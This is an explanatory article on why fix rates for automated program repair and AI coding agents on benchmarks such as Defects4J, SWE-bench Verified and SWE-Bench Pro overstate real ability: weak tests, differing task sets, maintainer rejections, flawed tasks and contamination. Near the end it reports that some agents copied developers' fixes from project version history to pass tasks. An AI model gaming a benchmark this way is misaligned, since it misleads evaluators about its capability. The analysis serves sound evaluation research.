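Wrong patches can be far more common on larger programs. One study collected 1,988 patches that the tool PraPR had generated for *Defects4J* bugs and that passed the tests. Only 83 (4%) were correct. That is a share of patches, not of bugs, and a tool can produce many passing patches for one bug. Still, passing the tests can be weak evidence that a patch is correct when a tool tries many small edits.

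Generating more tests from the developer's fixed version catches many of these patches. In another *Defects4J* study, researchers ran such tests on 638 patches that people had already labelled. The tests exposed 274 of the 381 patches labelled wrong (72%). They also flagged 16 of the 257 labelled correct for behaving differently from the developer's version. On closer inspection, ten of these were wrong patches that reviewers had mislabelled, and the other six were false alarms, some caused by invalid inputs or quirks in the developer's version.

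Filters that try to recognise bad patches without a reference fix can also reject good ones. One such filter compares how a program runs before and after a patch. It rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches and kept all 29 correct ones, but when tested on 194 fixes written by developers, it rejected 16.

### Why one system has two published figures

*Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback* reports fix rates on the student programs of 27.0% for DeepFix and 68.2% for DrRepair. A year later, in *Break-It-Fix-It*, Yasunaga and Liang reported 33.4% and 66.1% for the same two systems, and the differences are not due to misprints.

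DeepFix's figure changed because its developers revised their bug generator after publishing the first result.

DrRepair's fix rate most likely changed because the test set did. The 68.2% was measured on all 6,971 broken programs. Yasunaga and Liang needed real broken programs to train Break-It-Fix-It, so they trained on 80% of the collection and tested on the other 20%, or about 1,400 programs. They don't explain why DrRepair's figure is 2.1 points lower on the smaller set, but a random fifth of the programs would give a result within about 2.2 points of the full-set figure 19 times out of 20.

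The Break-It-Fix-It comparison may therefore mix two test sets. Its rates for two other systems, RLAssist and SampleFix, are identical to those the earlier paper reported for the full collection. The gain from 66.1% to 71.7% is sound, because Yasunaga and Liang measured both on the same programs. Comparisons with the older systems could be off by a point or two, but that hardly matters when the gaps are over 20 points.

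Scores on SWE-bench Verified can differ for a similar reason, because not every developer counts all 500 tasks. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch AI uses 484, leaving out tasks that don't run reliably on its computers. Suppose a model solves 360 of 477 tasks, or 75.5%. On all 500 it would score between 72.0% and 76.6%, depending on how it did on the missing 23. A one-point lead over a model tested on a different selection of tasks is therefore poor evidence that the leading model is better.

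Fix rates are usually much higher when a model is told where the bug is. SelfAPR, for example, fixed far fewer bugs when it had to find the faulty line itself, so a table that mixes the two conditions can easily rank systems in the wrong order.

### Retesting SWE-bench solutions

SWE-bench uses hidden tests, but it runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took 877 passing patches from three agents and ran every test file in each project. Sixty-eight patches (7.8%) failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

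They then had a language model write tests that would pass with the developer's fix and fail with the agent's, or the reverse. These tests showed that 260 of the 877 patches behaved differently from the developer's fix.

One of the differences was in SymPy, the mathematics library. With a certain setting turned on, SymPy's check for imaginary numbers wrongly flagged the coordinates of an ordinary point, so creating the point failed with an error. The developers corrected the check, while the agent's patch skipped it whenever the setting was on. With the agent's patch, ordinary points worked, but so did points with imaginary coordinates, which SymPy is supposed to reject and which none of the official tests covered.

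Different behaviour isn't always wrong, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct, and couldn't decide about 51, often because the issue didn't specify what should happen. If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 are wrong. Another 23 patches failed the full test suites without showing up in the comparison, which brings the total to about 97, or 11% of the passing patches. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the share would be about 31%. The range is wide mainly because the issues are vague, and more testing can't fix that.

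Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, retested a much larger set: 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. They strengthened the tests in two stages:

1. GPT-5 wrote new tests for each task, including tests for code related to the fix that the existing ones never ran.
2. GPT-5 then planted subtle faults in the developers' fixes. When a faulty version still passed, it wrote a test to catch it.

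After the second stage, a form of mutation testing, 251 tasks had at least one previously passing patch that failed, up from 198.

The new tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%). The top system fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place. Yu and colleagues also tried their method on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, so even a benchmark that is hard for agents can have weak tests.

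Stronger tests can be too strict and reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 with new tests that required details specific to the developer's fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the main results. Excluding those 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15%.

They also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error, and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. This doesn't show how many rejections were fair. In their main example, Django had to pass a database password to another program. The developers' fix converted the password to text first, while 25 agent patches skipped that step and failed a new test that used a numeric password. The other program requires text, so the test has a sound basis. But the task was to change how Django passed the password, and engineers could reasonably disagree about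 whether that included handling numeric passwords.

An earlier manual check gave a result in the same range. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), researchers examined 251 patches that SWE-Agent, an early coding agent, produced with GPT-4, and found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed the tests. The checks covered different agents and used different standards, so they don't show whether the problem is growing or shrinking.

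### What maintainers would accept

A correct patch may still be unfit to merge into a project's main code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches as they normally would. Five models wrote the patches, which covered 95 tasks, but the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written them. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

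Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68%, so a model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

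The size of the gap depends on the acceptance rate for human fixes. METR's sample had only 47 of these, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. By a rough calculation from METR's published averages, the gap would be about 16 points if the rate were 55% and 30 points if it were 81%, which is substantial either way. Without any adjustment for human fixes, the gap is 35 points.

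The maintainers' main reasons for rejecting a patch were that it didn't solve the problem, that it broke other code, or that it was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons suggest that the tests missed a wrong patch. GPT-5 had noticeably more trouble with code quality than the Claude models did.

METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the results may not apply to the agents of late 2026. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. On the other hand, METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made acceptance easier.

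### Flawed tasks and remembered answers

Weak tests make scores too high, while tests that reject correct patches make them too low. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

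- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One task's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the issue didn't ask for. One issue described a single fault in a SymPy function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a model often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed. That is well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10%, which was based partly on the fact that maintainers had merged the original fixes. A maintainer's approval shows that the fix was good, but the issue may still lack the information someone else would need to pass the same tests.

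OpenAI also found evidence of contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. It used GPT-5 to probe three models about the tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a third fix from little more than the task's ID number. GPT-5.2's written reasoning also mentioned a Django option called `edit_only` and dated its addition to around version 4.1. The hidden tests needed this option, but the issue did not explicitly ask for it.

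These examples show that models remember some answers, but not how much this raises their scores. In late 2026, Chen and colleagues reported 97.0% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. That means at most 15 failures in 500 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written. Either the model had seen the answers, or it was very good at guessing unstated requirements, or the reviewers were too pessimistic. The model scored much lower on DeepSWE, whose solutions were never public. Remembered answers could explain the difference, but DeepSWE's tasks are also longer.

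OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then reviewed separately. A researcher working from the agents' findings judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions and tests that incomplete fixes could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task that called for a single space where the hidden test expected two.

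In June, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE. Some agents had copied the developers' fix from the project's version history, which they could do without remembering it from training.

### Six questions for one 2026 score

According to OpenAI's July audit, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Readers can ask the same questions about any fix rate.

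| Question | Answer for the 80.3% |
|---|---|
| What did a patch have to pass? | Hidden tests for the change, and tests that existing features still worked. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks. |
| How many attempts did the system have, and what chose the winner? | OpenAI's audit doesn't say. |
| What help did it get? | No fault location, but the benchmark's makers added requirements and interface details to the original issues. |
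| Which tasks count? | All 731 public tasks, including the 200 to 249 that OpenAI's reviewers judged broken. |
| Could the system have known the answer? | Yes. OpenAI found some contamination, though less than in SWE-bench Verified, and some agents copied fixes from project histories. |
| Did anyone review the patches? | The score comes from tests alone. In METR's study of older models on SWE-bench Verified, maintainers accepted far fewer patches than the tests did. |

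The figures also give a range for the top model's results on sound tasks. Its score of 80.3% is 587 passes. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, the other 482 were sound, and the model passed at least 338 of those (70%) and possibly all of them. The earlier score of 23.3% was 170 passes, 417 fewer. Even if all 249 broken tasks went from a failure to a pass, at least 168 of the additional passes were on sound tasks. Broken tasks can't explain the whole rise, but the scores alone don't show how many of the new answers the models worked out for themselves.
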